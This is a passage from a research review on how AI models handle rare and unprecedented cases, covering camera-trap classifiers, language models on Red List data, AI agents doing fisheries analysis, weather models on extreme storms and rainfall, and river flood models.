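The rare species' models also showed signs of overfitting. A cutoff that excludes the lowest-scoring tenth of the sightings used to build a model should also exclude about a tenth of the held-back sightings. It did for the common species, but it excluded 17–29% for the rare ones. The study therefore supports O'Shea-Wheller and Murray on common lizards, but it cannot show whether the maps work for the Mackenzie and scree skinks.

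### Camera traps at new sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) described the same problem in camera traps. According to Fergus's summary in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), classifiers scored much better on new pictures from the cameras used in training than on pictures from new cameras, largely because a fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background. A model can learn, for instance, that a picture with a certain fallen log usually shows a badger.

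Many studies still don't test models beyond their training data. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 camera-trap studies published since 2020 and found that 62% did, a share that has not risen in that time. Where studies measured the loss in performance, it ranged from six to nearly seventy points, though each study used its own measure. Because the range is so wide, knowing that scores usually fall at new sites does little to predict how one model will do at one site. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which introduces a detector for British mammals, states that the detector's high scores do not show it will work at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season, because such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

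SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for camera traps, was trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. When its confidence in a species is too low, it gives a genus, a family or just "animal" instead. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that, on camera-trap projects held out for testing, SpeciesNet named a species 83% of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases, so it named the correct species in about 78% of all cases.

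SpeciesNet did less well on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, used to compare four models. It named a species in only 57% of them, and 93.6% of those names were right, so it identified 53% of all images correctly. In another 32% it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as wrong because a system that alerts rangers to buffalo would not react to them. Counting them as right would raise the figure to about 85%. SpeciesNet's main failure at these sites was therefore to give labels that were too broad, which is milder than the confident errors Murray describes.

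The losses varied widely between species. SpeciesNet's recall was 0.22 or lower for the roan antelope, aardvark, helmeted guineafowl, rhinoceros and common duiker. In Fergus's test on 20,212 British images, SpeciesNet's recall was also low for several species, even when the right broader group counted as correct. It recognised 60% of the pheasants, about half of the hedgehogs, roe deer and horses, 38% of the carrion crows and only 22% of the woodpigeons.

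A recall of 0.22 is too low for a reserve that wants to protect rhinos. But low recall at a new site is not in itself evidence that a model fails on rare species, because the species it misses may be common. Woodpigeons and crows are among the most familiar birds in Britain, and the common duiker and guineafowl are widespread in Africa.

One model in the African test, DeepFaune-SSA, kept up its performance. It was trained on 52,292 images of 33 kinds of African animal, none of them from the three test collections. It identified 90% of the test images correctly, with little difference between desert, savanna and woodland, and had the highest recall of the four models for all 26 species tested. Fergus developed this model, so an independent test would be more convincing. Two other models he trained on the same regional data reached only 55–56%, mainly because they failed to find an animal in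 about a quarter of the images. DeepFaune-SSA uses MegaDetector, a general animal detector trained on millions of images from many projects, to find the animal, and then identifies it in a cropped picture. Cropping also removes most of the background, so the model learns less about background objects such as fallen logs.

Performance can also vary from one camera to the next. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a successor to BioCLIP, at 546 cameras. The model was given a list of the species to expect at each one. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Predicting which cameras will suit the model is still an open problem. Jeon and colleagues left species with fewer than ten images in a given period out of the main scores and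 evaluated them separately.

Jeon and colleagues also found that local data can go out of date. At 20 cameras, they retrained the model on all the images collected so far and tested it on images from the next period, usually a month. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without retraining to 53.2% with it, because there were few examples of most species and because both the animals and the background changed between periods. More careful retraining raised it to 82.2%. If a camera's pictures change this much within months, the results of a local test in May may not hold in October, and users would have to repeat the test.

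### Rare types hidden inside a class

A model can also fail on a rare type of case without anyone noticing, because the labels don't distinguish that type from the rest of its class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures labelled "squirrel", 990 of grey squirrels and 10 of red ones. A model that recognises every grey squirrel and misses every red one has a recall of 99% on the class. Someone would have to label the two species separately to see the failure.

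Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this "hidden stratification" in a study of medical images. In one example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, than on patients without one. The score for the whole class therefore overstated how well the model did on untreated patients, who most need a correct diagnosis.

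Fergus's recent British test used DeepFaune-UK, a model he had trained to distinguish native red squirrels from invasive greys. On held-back images from the training sites, its F1 was 0.99 for both species (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The new images included three of red squirrels, and the model labelled all three as grey. Its F1 on red squirrels was therefore 0 when it had to name the exact species, although it was 1 when any squirrel label counted as correct.

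The three images come from a single sequence, so they are little more than one encounter with one animal. But they show that a near-perfect score at the training sites doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Fergus discusses feeders that would give contraceptive bait to grey squirrels and traps that would catch only greys. In either case, a mistake like this one would expose a protected red squirrel to harm.

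Hidden types also appear when taxonomists divide a species. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a porcupine, *Coendou vossi*, that researchers separated from a group of similar porcupines in 2025. ChatGPT used an outdated name for a picture of it. That name would count as correct in a collection labelled before 2025, so a perfect score there would not show whether a model can recognise the new species.

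### Language models and agents in ecological work

Conservation groups have started to use general-purpose AI as well as specialised classifiers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five language models on 21,955 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3-27B and Llama 3.3-70B. They had to choose each species' taxonomic group from a list, name the countries where it lives, identify its threats and give its Red List category, such as Endangered or Least Concern.

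| Task | Average of the five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic group | 94.9% | 96.9–99.5% (GPT-4.1) |
| Threats | 46.4% | 47.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Countries | 45.6% | 53.4% (GPT-4.1) |
| Red List category | 27.2% | 42.8% (GPT-4.1) |

The scores for threats and countries include partial credit. On a stricter measure, only 23% of the countries the models named were correct. The models also did 6.5% better on vertebrates than on invertebrates, as one would expect if they know less about less-studied animals.

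Uryu concludes that the models can retrieve knowledge but cannot reason about conservation. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the category of an assessed species is a published fact, and a model can get it wrong by forgetting it or by remembering an earlier assessment. Uryu also excluded web search and models specialised in reasoning, which might have improved the results. Still, 27% is a poor result. Least Concern is by far the most common category on the Red List, so a model that always gave that answer might well have scored higher, just as constant forecasts of "no tornado" scored higher than Finley's forecasts.

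Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*, a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a second test, in which they gave AI agents, which write and run code by themselves, three tasks in fisheries science. They ran each task ten times with each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and a version of Kimi K2 running on better hardware. The first task was a common statistical analysis of fish numbers and coral habitat. The other two were a growth curve and an estimate of a fishery's catch per young fish. The researchers chose these two partly because language models have probably seen few examples of them.

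The agents often produced tidy reports with mistakes in the method. In the catch estimate, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural deaths to the youngest age group, despite instructions not to. If 20% of fish die naturally each year, this mistake makes every later age group 20% too small and the estimated catch too low. Results also varied a good deal between runs, so one good run did not guarantee another.

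Even in the common analysis, none of the agents checked whether the predictors were strongly correlated, which they were. The check is a standard step, but the researchers had deliberately left it out of the instructions. The blog post gives no scores or comparison with human analysts, so it shows what kinds of mistakes to look for but not how often they occur.

All the models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The fisheries researchers added Sonnet 4.5, which came out while their study was under review, and it made the same mistake about natural deaths as its predecessor. Paez Salamanca tried a later model, GPT-5.2, on a different task, naming the species in 10,000 photographs of vertebrates that occur in Colombia. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify sightings. Accuracy was higher for species with more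 photographs on the site. For species with fewer photographs than 90% of the others, the estimated accuracy was 6–12% in most vertebrate groups but 41% for mammals.

This result links errors to scarcity more directly than the SpeciesNet tests do, because it compares well-photographed and poorly photographed species within one test. But the test was harsh because GPT-5.2 had to name a species for every picture, whereas a conservation group could let it answer "unknown" and send uncertain cases to an expert. The number of photographs on iNaturalist is also only a rough guide to what was in the model's training data.

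### The shortage of rare cases in local tests

The main reply to O'Shea-Wheller and Murray is that local tests take a lot of work and usually contain even fewer rare cases than benchmarks do. Bourke and colleagues needed more than 1,200 trap placements to catch a scree skink four times. Alsini mentions a survey of a little-known armadillo that needed 291 trap-nights to get four photographs. For the British test, Fergus checked 21,640 images by hand and ended up with three of red squirrels and three of muntjac deer, each set from a single sequence. Preview tools make it easy to run a model on such images, but people still have to find and label the animals.

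A benchmark can pool rare cases from many places. If a species has three photographs at each of a hundred sites, the benchmark has 300 in total, which is enough to estimate recall overall but not at any one site. Keeping whole sites out of training, a form of block hold-out, has some of the advantages of both pooled and single-site testing (see [how to test a model when rare cases are few](#)).

Local tests are better at measuring false alarms, because false alarms come from common animals. In the British test, the newer version of DeepFaune-UK labelled 242 images as muntjac. None showed a muntjac, and 203 showed roe deer. The test had only three real muntjac images, far too few to estimate the model's recall, but it was enough to show that anyone using the model to monitor muntjac would need to check its alarms.

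The African test has the same limitation for some of the animals that matter most. Seven of DeepFaune-SSA's 33 classes were absent from the test images, including the gorilla, the chimpanzee, the giant pangolin and the bongo, a forest antelope. Conservation groups in Uganda and Kenya have already used camera alerts based on earlier models to watch for giant pangolins and mountain bongos. Fergus could show that DeepFaune-SSA mistook 76 aardvarks for giant pangolins and 68 elands for bongos, but not how many real pangolins or bongos it would miss. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray could answer that a lack of local cases does not make the benchmark score more trustworthy, and the giant pangolin currently has neither a local test nor a benchmark from new sites.

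## Whether a model can predict events more extreme than any in its training data

The four views imply different predictions about how a model will perform when weather or river conditions are more extreme than any in its training data. If neural networks cannot extrapolate, a model that has never trained on a major hurricane should fail to forecast one, whether it produces a single value or an ensemble. If the reported failures come mainly from smoothing and scoring, ensembles judged by proper scores should perform about as well on unprecedented events as on ordinary ones. Researchers who blame scarce data expect errors to grow inside the training range, wherever examples are few, and to shrink when a model is given similar examples from elsewhere. If benchmark scores do not predict performance in the field, a good score on ordinary weather will not indicate that a model will fail on unprecedented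 events.

Tests on local records cannot separate these explanations well, because weather that sets a record in one place is often ordinary elsewhere in the training data. A more direct test is to delete the strongest events from the training data, retrain the model and check its forecasts of such events.

### Hurricanes removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this test on Nvidia's FourCastNet, which they chose because it is the cheapest of the leading AI weather models to train. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

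| Version | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No major cyclones | All times with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no major cyclones |
| No western Pacific | Times with a major cyclone in the western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Times with a major cyclone in the North Atlantic |

Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. ERA5 underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, so the categories here are relative to ERA5. A major cyclone falls below 988 hPa, and a Category 5 storm stays below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The researchers trained five models on each version of the training data, using different random starting values, for 25 models in all. They tested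 the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Its pressure in ERA5 was 960 hPa, according to a summary by Sun and colleagues in *SIAM News*. When the training data was complete or had samples removed at random, almost all of the 255 forecasts fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When major cyclones were removed from the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days.

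The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models trained without major cyclones did fairly well for about a day. Then, as the predicted pressure approached 988 hPa, the predicted storm nearly stopped strengthening. When a forecast began as the storm was passing from Category 4 to 5, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

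All the versions have the same design and training method, so smoothing towards the mean cannot by itself explain the difference between them. Nor can the amount of data, since removing data at random did little harm. The models trained without major cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1–2 storms, so the problem did not show up in the usual average scores.

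However, the way the storms were deleted may have made the failure worse. Suppose that ten storms in the original data reached 990 hPa and five of them then deepened past 988. Deleting the deeper stages, and the steps that led into them, leaves only examples in which a storm at 990 hPa stopped strengthening. A model trained on the remaining data would learn that storms stall there, even though half of them actually kept strengthening. In an unedited record, only a few storms come close to the maximum intensity, so the model would learn this pattern less strongly. The deletion method could account for some of the stalling near 988 hPa, and perhaps some of the weakening.

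The training data without major cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these examples did not help. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, while a mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and can have light winds despite low pressure. Someone who checked only the range of pressures in the training data would have wrongly concluded that it already covered storms like Hurricane Lee.

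Tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without major cyclones in one basin predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the models trained on the full data for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms but worse overall, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounts for 51% of the data removed in the worldwide version, while the North Atlantic accounts for only 9%.

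Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic law of tropical cyclones, the balance between the pressure difference that pulls air inwards and the forces that push it outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre, even when the model was trained on the full data and forecast strong storms fairly well. Forcing a model to satisfy the balance might therefore not help it forecast unseen storms.

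This experiment is the best evidence that an AI weather model can fail because its training data lacks strong examples. But it used only one early deterministic model, and the jump from Category 2 to Category 5 is large. It doesn't show whether a model could forecast a storm slightly stronger than any in its training data, and most records are broken by small margins.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

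The one-basin result suggests that predicting an "unprecedented" event can mean two different things. A model can extrapolate, learning about a strong event from weaker ones, or translocate, applying what it learned from equally strong events in other regions. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to explain why GraphCast did well on the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024.

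The table gives the peak 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a square of 100 km by 100 km around the city.

| | Peak rainfall |
|---|---|
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| Previous maximum in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast's forecast went far above the local maximum, so the model had no hard cap there. FuXi's five-day forecast looks capped, but its one-day forecast also passed that maximum. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute most of FuXi's five-day shortfall to smoothing, which gets much worse in FuXi at longer lead times. The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

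The rain and the northward flow of moisture were both unprecedented for Dubai, but not for the Northern Hemisphere between 20° and 50°. Sun and colleagues searched the training data for storms of the same type and found many with as much rain or more, including one with 126 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast may have learned from those storms.

They also measured which parts of the globe influence GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai, by calculating how much the predicted rain changes when each input changes slightly. Even for a forecast six hours ahead, the influence stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They read this as support for translocation, but the evidence is weak because the measurement shows which of today's conditions affect today's forecast, not which past storms shaped the model. A better reason to expect translocation is that GraphCast applies the same learned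 calculations at every point on its global mesh, so a storm over Florida in the training data also adjusts the calculation used over Dubai.

Only retraining GraphCast without those other storms could confirm the explanation, and Sun and colleagues judged that too expensive. Instead, they looked for signs of extrapolation in forecasts of the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020–2023. These storms brought 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is within the training range, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. If a model falls this far short on events similar to those in its training data, its errors on bigger ones are weak evidence about extrapolation. The forecaster's dilemma also applies, because Sun and colleagues chose the five storms for how much rain fell.

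The results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to interpret because models can apply what they learn about extremes in one region to another. The records in their study were local, so the training data must have included similar temperatures elsewhere for many of them. If models transferred this learning perfectly, GraphCast should have had little trouble with the records. Its larger errors on them suggest either that the transfer is incomplete, as it was for the hurricanes, or that smoothing lowered the forecasts.

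### Generating the rain of an unseen hurricane

One recent model has generated storms more extreme than those it trained on, although it does not forecast them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a diffusion model trained on a decade of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas. The training data excluded the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from the storm's initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms.

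For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall steadily with storm severity. Sixty-four versions generated from a single hour of Harvey's rain lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record.

These results are evidence against the idea that a neural network can only reproduce the range of its training data. They are much weaker evidence about forecasting, because StormGen's setting specified in advance that the storm would be extreme, which a forecaster needs to find out. Some of the withheld storms may also have been new combinations of familiar durations and peaks. Tsao and colleagues present the output as scenarios for testing flood defences.

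### Whether river models level off below the largest floods

The most widely used neural network for rivers is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes weather data day by day, usually for a year, and keeps a set of internal numbers that act as a memory of, for example, snow and soil moisture. Gates in the network control how much of each day's weather enters the memory and how much of the old memory stays.

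Hydrologists long assumed that such a model would do worse on extreme floods than one based on physical processes. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this in 498 US catchments. They trained models only on years without a flood above the five-year level, which a river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any given year, and tested them on years with larger floods. The fit in the table is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow.

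| Median over catchments | LSTM | LSTM that conserves water | Sacramento model | US National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit over the test years | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Bias in the highest 2% of flows | −17% | −24% | −31% | −20% |

The ordinary LSTM did best, even though the National Water Model had the advantage of being calibrated on other years, which could include large floods. Forcing the LSTM to account for all the water made it worse. These results were strong evidence against the old assumption, but both rows of the table include many flows well within the training range.

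Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the design in 531 catchments and analyzed the largest peaks separately. They compared an LSTM with HBV, a traditional model that treats a catchment as connected buckets. In each bucket, the change in stored water equals what flows in minus what flows out. They also tested a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV and the bucket equations calculate the flow.

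The LSTM had the best overall fit, at 0.75, against 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. On floods above the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid did about equally well, and the differences between them were smaller than those between training runs of the same model. On floods above the 50-year level, every model was off by close to 60%. On this evidence, the hybrid's equations did not prevent large errors on the most extreme floods or give it a clear advantage over the LSTM.

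The LSTM did have a ceiling, however. Its predicted flow is a weighted sum of its internal outputs,

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where b and the weights w are fixed after training and each h lies between −1 and 1. However much rain falls, the flow can therefore never exceed

b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|.

In this test the ceiling was 83.9 mm a day (hydrologists divide flow by catchment area to compare it with rainfall). The LSTM's highest prediction was 78.9 mm, while a few observed floods exceeded 200 mm. The ceiling mattered most in the wet Pacific Northwest. Of the ten catchments there with the worst errors on floods above the 100-year level, seven had floods too large for the LSTM to predict, whatever weather data it was given.

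Most catchments never come near such flows, which helps explain why the LSTM performs well elsewhere despite the ceiling. A 100-year flood in a dry catchment may be smaller, per square kilometre, than an ordinary winter flood in a wet one. Because one LSTM trains on all the catchments together, many locally unprecedented floods require the model only to apply what it learned from other catchments, as with the hurricanes from another ocean.

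Deleting large floods from the training data probably lowered the highest flow the models could predict. Baste, Klotz and colleagues avoided this in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (2025) by training models on all the data from 196 Swiss catchments and then testing them on artificial storms. In 25 of the catchments, they replaced the rain on 201 very wet dates with rainfall expected only once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

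An LSTM trained on floods of up to 183 mm a day could predict no more than 73 mm, and its highest actual prediction was 60 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not push it higher. A larger network trained on Swiss and US data together reached 110 mm, far below the 299 mm maximum in its training data.

The LSTM also responded too weakly as the storms grew. The table compares one-day storms expected once in 300 years with those expected once in 50 years.

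| Increase from the 50-year to the 300-year storm | Rainfall | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three catchments with the strongest response | 39% | 6% | 51% |
| Strongest event in each of the 25 catchments | 43% | 25% | 48% |

In a real catchment, the share of rain that runs off usually rises in bigger storms because more of the ground is already saturated. The LSTM predicted a falling share, and Baste and colleagues found that its gates kept much of the extra rain out of its memory. The hybrid's response is more plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody knows the true flow for an artificial storm. On real peaks in the test period, the hybrid had larger errors than the LSTM.

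An LSTM that levels off at a third of the largest flood in its training data fails even on floods within the range it was trained on. Only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01%, had flows above that level, so fitting them would have done little to reduce the training loss. This fits the view that rare cases get too little weight. Baste and colleagues tried other loss functions and more varied data, which helped but did not remove the problem.

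The strongest result for hybrids comes from *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026). Its hybrid also uses the bucket equations of HBV, but it runs hourly and calculates how water moves down the river network. Its overall fit was about the same as an hourly LSTM's, at 0.71 compared with 0.73. On floods above the 100-year level, the LSTM's typical error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The hybrid's typical timing error was also smaller, at 3 hours compared with 5.5.

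The two models used different rainfall data, so some of the gain may come from better rainfall data rather than the equations. Comparing two versions of the hybrid gives clearer evidence. Yang and colleagues added a fast route for rain that falls too quickly to soak into the ground, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had suspected was missing from their hybrid. Overall fit barely changed (0.706 to 0.710), but errors on flood peaks fell at every level of rarity. Equations seem to help with extreme floods when they include the process that produces those floods, and conserving water alone is not enough.

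### Warnings of ecosystem collapse

Ecologists face a harder version of the problem when they try to predict the collapse of a lake or a fishery, because a particular ecosystem may have no earlier collapse in its record. They look instead for signs that it is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. If a share a of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, and random shocks have variance σ², the ecosystem's own variance is

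σ² ÷ (1 − a²).

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Rising variance and a rising correlation between successive measurements can therefore signal an approaching tipping point.

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network on simulated data from randomly generated equations, some of which were approaching a tipping point. They tested it on 268 real and simulated series from ecology, climate, epidemiology and engineering. It detected more coming transitions than the two standard warning signs, with fewer false alarms. The approach resembles translocation, because very different systems behave like one of a few simple equations near a tipping point, so a network can learn the pattern in simulations and recognise it in a real system.

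The method depends on real collapses following that pattern. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found few changes of the kind the theory describes. Most warning signs did no better than chance, and a different neural network from the 2021 one did poorly. A lake changed by a sudden shock, such as an invasive species, may give no sign of slowing down beforehand, and training a network on more simulated tipping points would not help it predict that change.

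### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers still disagree about whether AI weather models can predict unprecedented extremes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such extremes among the models' known failures. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that results from newer ensemble models challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. Both positions could be correct, because the first rests largely on a deterministic model whose training data contained no major cyclones, and the second on ensembles trained on all available data.

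Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without extreme events to find out how much their forecasts depend on similar events in the training data. For record heat, that would mean training an ensemble model on the full data, on data with random days removed, on data without extreme heat anywhere, and on data without extreme heat in one region. Using proper scores on every day of the test period would avoid the forecaster's dilemma. If the ensemble trained without any extreme heat still gave reliable probabilities for it, the case that neural networks cannot extrapolate would be much weaker. If only the ensemble trained without extreme heat in one region did so, the models would be relying on examples from other regions, and they could still fail to predict heat unprecedented anywhere in the world. Removing the hottest 0.1% of days, then 1%, then 5% would show how far beyond its training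 data a model can predict.

Such experiments require a lot of computing. Training one FourCastNet took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 versions needed roughly 700 processor-days, and newer models generally need more. Another drawback, described earlier, is that deleting events leaves only the storms that stopped strengthening.

Sun and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't require deleting data. A physics-based climate model can simulate hundreds of years of weather, and an AI model can train on a short part of that simulation. The rest will contain events stronger than any in that part, and the AI model's predictions can be compared with their known frequencies. The result would apply directly to the simulated climate and only indirectly to the real one.

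The most useful next test for rivers would be to train an LSTM and a hybrid model with a fast route for heavy rain on the same rainfall data, then score both on real floods larger, per square kilometre, than any in the training data from any catchment. Studies so far have used floods that were unprecedented only locally, artificial storms with no observed flow, or different rainfall data for the two models.

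## Which scores, reference data and test cases give a fair verdict

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same forecasts if they choose different scores, different datasets to treat as the truth or different sets of cases to count. For extremes, each of these choices can change which model ranks first. Van Velthoven and colleagues varied all three in a study of record heat, cold and wind, and their results show how much of the disagreement about AI weather models comes from how the models are evaluated. Ecologists face similar choices when they score maps of rare species.

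### Four AI ensembles beyond the record

The study compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with four AI ensembles over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. The AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, which Wessel and colleagues also tested; GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast; and ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, which both run on a coarse grid. None of the four had trained on data from after 2021. A record was any value beyond the ERA5 extreme for that grid cell and month in 1979–2021. Every record was therefore new to the AI models at that place and time of year, although similar weather may have occurred elsewhere.

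Van Velthoven and colleagues then moved the threshold further out. For heat it was

threshold = old record + k × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the month's highest temperature across the 43 years. If the July record is 38°C and s is 1.5°C, then k = 2 counts only temperatures above 41°C. The table shows how much the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one two days ahead, using the threshold-weighted CRPS.

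| | Improvement at the old record (k = 0) | Improvement at k = 2 | Cases beyond the old record | Cases beyond k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 5,129 | 28 |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 1,665 | 203 |
| Wind | 16–19% for three models; GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three models still ahead; GenCast-mini 37% worse | 2,971 | 200 |

The lead shrank as forecasts looked further ahead. At ten days, the improvement on heat was 2–10% at the old record and 26–46% at k = 2. For wind at k = 2 and the same ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

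These results count against the idea that AI models in general fail beyond local records. But the heat result at k = 2 is weaker than it looks. A case is one grid cell at one of two times of day, so a single heatwave covering seven cells for two days could account for all 28 cases with heat that extreme. The test had about 4.8 million cases, and the score at k = 2 depends heavily on the millions without it.

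### Misses and false alarms

Van Velthoven and colleagues separated the penalty for giving a record too little probability when it happens from the penalty for giving it too much when it doesn't. For heat records two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics-based ensemble, but about 99% of this gain came from cases where no record was set. When a record was set, its penalty above the threshold was almost the same as the ensemble's, and its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse (1.345°C against 1.305°C). The other three AI models improved on the ensemble in both kinds of case, with 54–58% of their gain coming from cases without a record.

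At k = 2 the contrast was sharper. WeatherNext 2 had a 61% better threshold-weighted score but an 18% worse CRPS on the 28 hot cases. For cold at k = 2, however, all four AI models had smaller penalties than the physics-based ensemble on the extreme cases themselves. WeatherNext 2's penalty was 0.379°C, about half the ensemble's 0.737°C.

The slightly worse error on heat records is not strong evidence against WeatherNext 2, because scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred favours models that forecast extremes too often (the forecaster's dilemma). The physics-based ensemble forecast heat beyond k = 2 about eight times as often as it occurred, which helps it on the few cases that turned out that hot. Still, a model that gains only by producing fewer false alarms may not have become any better at forecasting extremes.

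In an invented example, a record is possible on 100 hot days and is set on 10 of them. Forecaster A gives a 40% chance every day, and B gives 10% every day. C gives 30% on 20 days, which include 6 of the records, and 5% on the other 80, which include the remaining 4. The table shows their total Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Penalty on the 10 records | Penalty on the 90 other days | Total |
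|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 40% | 3.60 | 14.40 | 18.00 |
| B: always 10% | 8.10 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| C: 30% or 5% | 6.55 | 1.45 | 8.00 |

B's score is half of A's, although B is no better at identifying which days will bring a record. The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, and anyone with a list of A's past forecasts could have made the same correction. C has some ability to identify dangerous days, but this improves the score by only one more point. Fewer false alarms therefore help people who use a model's probabilities without correcting them. The improvement is evidence that a model has learned more about the weather only if it remains after both models' probabilities are corrected.

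Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) made such a correction on real forecasts in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*. They compared their neural network, which turns Pangu-Weather's single forecast into an ensemble, with WeatherNext 2 after a standard statistical correction. Over the first seven days of the forecasts, their method had the better Brier score for heat records in 2022, 21.2 against 23.8 (in ten-thousandths). Cases without a record added 6.4 less to its score than to WeatherNext 2's, while the records added 3.9 more. They then adjusted WeatherNext 2's record probabilities to match how often records had followed similar forecasts in the previous 60 days. WeatherNext 2's score fell to 21.0, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

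Eight to ten days ahead, their method predicted about the right number of records, 1.09 for each one observed, while the corrected WeatherNext 2 predicted 2.73. But WeatherNext 2 ranked the cases much better, with an AUC of 0.965 against 0.889. A weather service that can adjust probabilities should prefer WeatherNext 2 at that range, because an adjustment can correct the number of alarms but not the ranking of the days.

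Van Velthoven and colleagues did not correct the physics-based ensemble, so nobody knows how much of the AI lead at k = 2 would remain after correction. The correction would need to target the tail. When Wang and colleagues applied the standard correction to the physics-based ensemble, its CRPS over all temperatures improved from 1.02°C to 0.82°C. However, its Brier score for records got worse, because the corrected ensemble forecast 2.8 records for each one observed.

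### How the reference data change the ranking

Nobody measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate, usually either ERA5 or the analysis from which HRES starts. Wessel and colleagues note that the HRES analysis comes from a newer version of the European Centre's model than ERA5 does, with a 9 km grid instead of a 31 km one, and that the two differ most over mountains. They also often differ on which cases are records. On the coarser grid that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, ERA5 had 7,754 heat-record cases in 2020 and the HRES analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 cases were in both.

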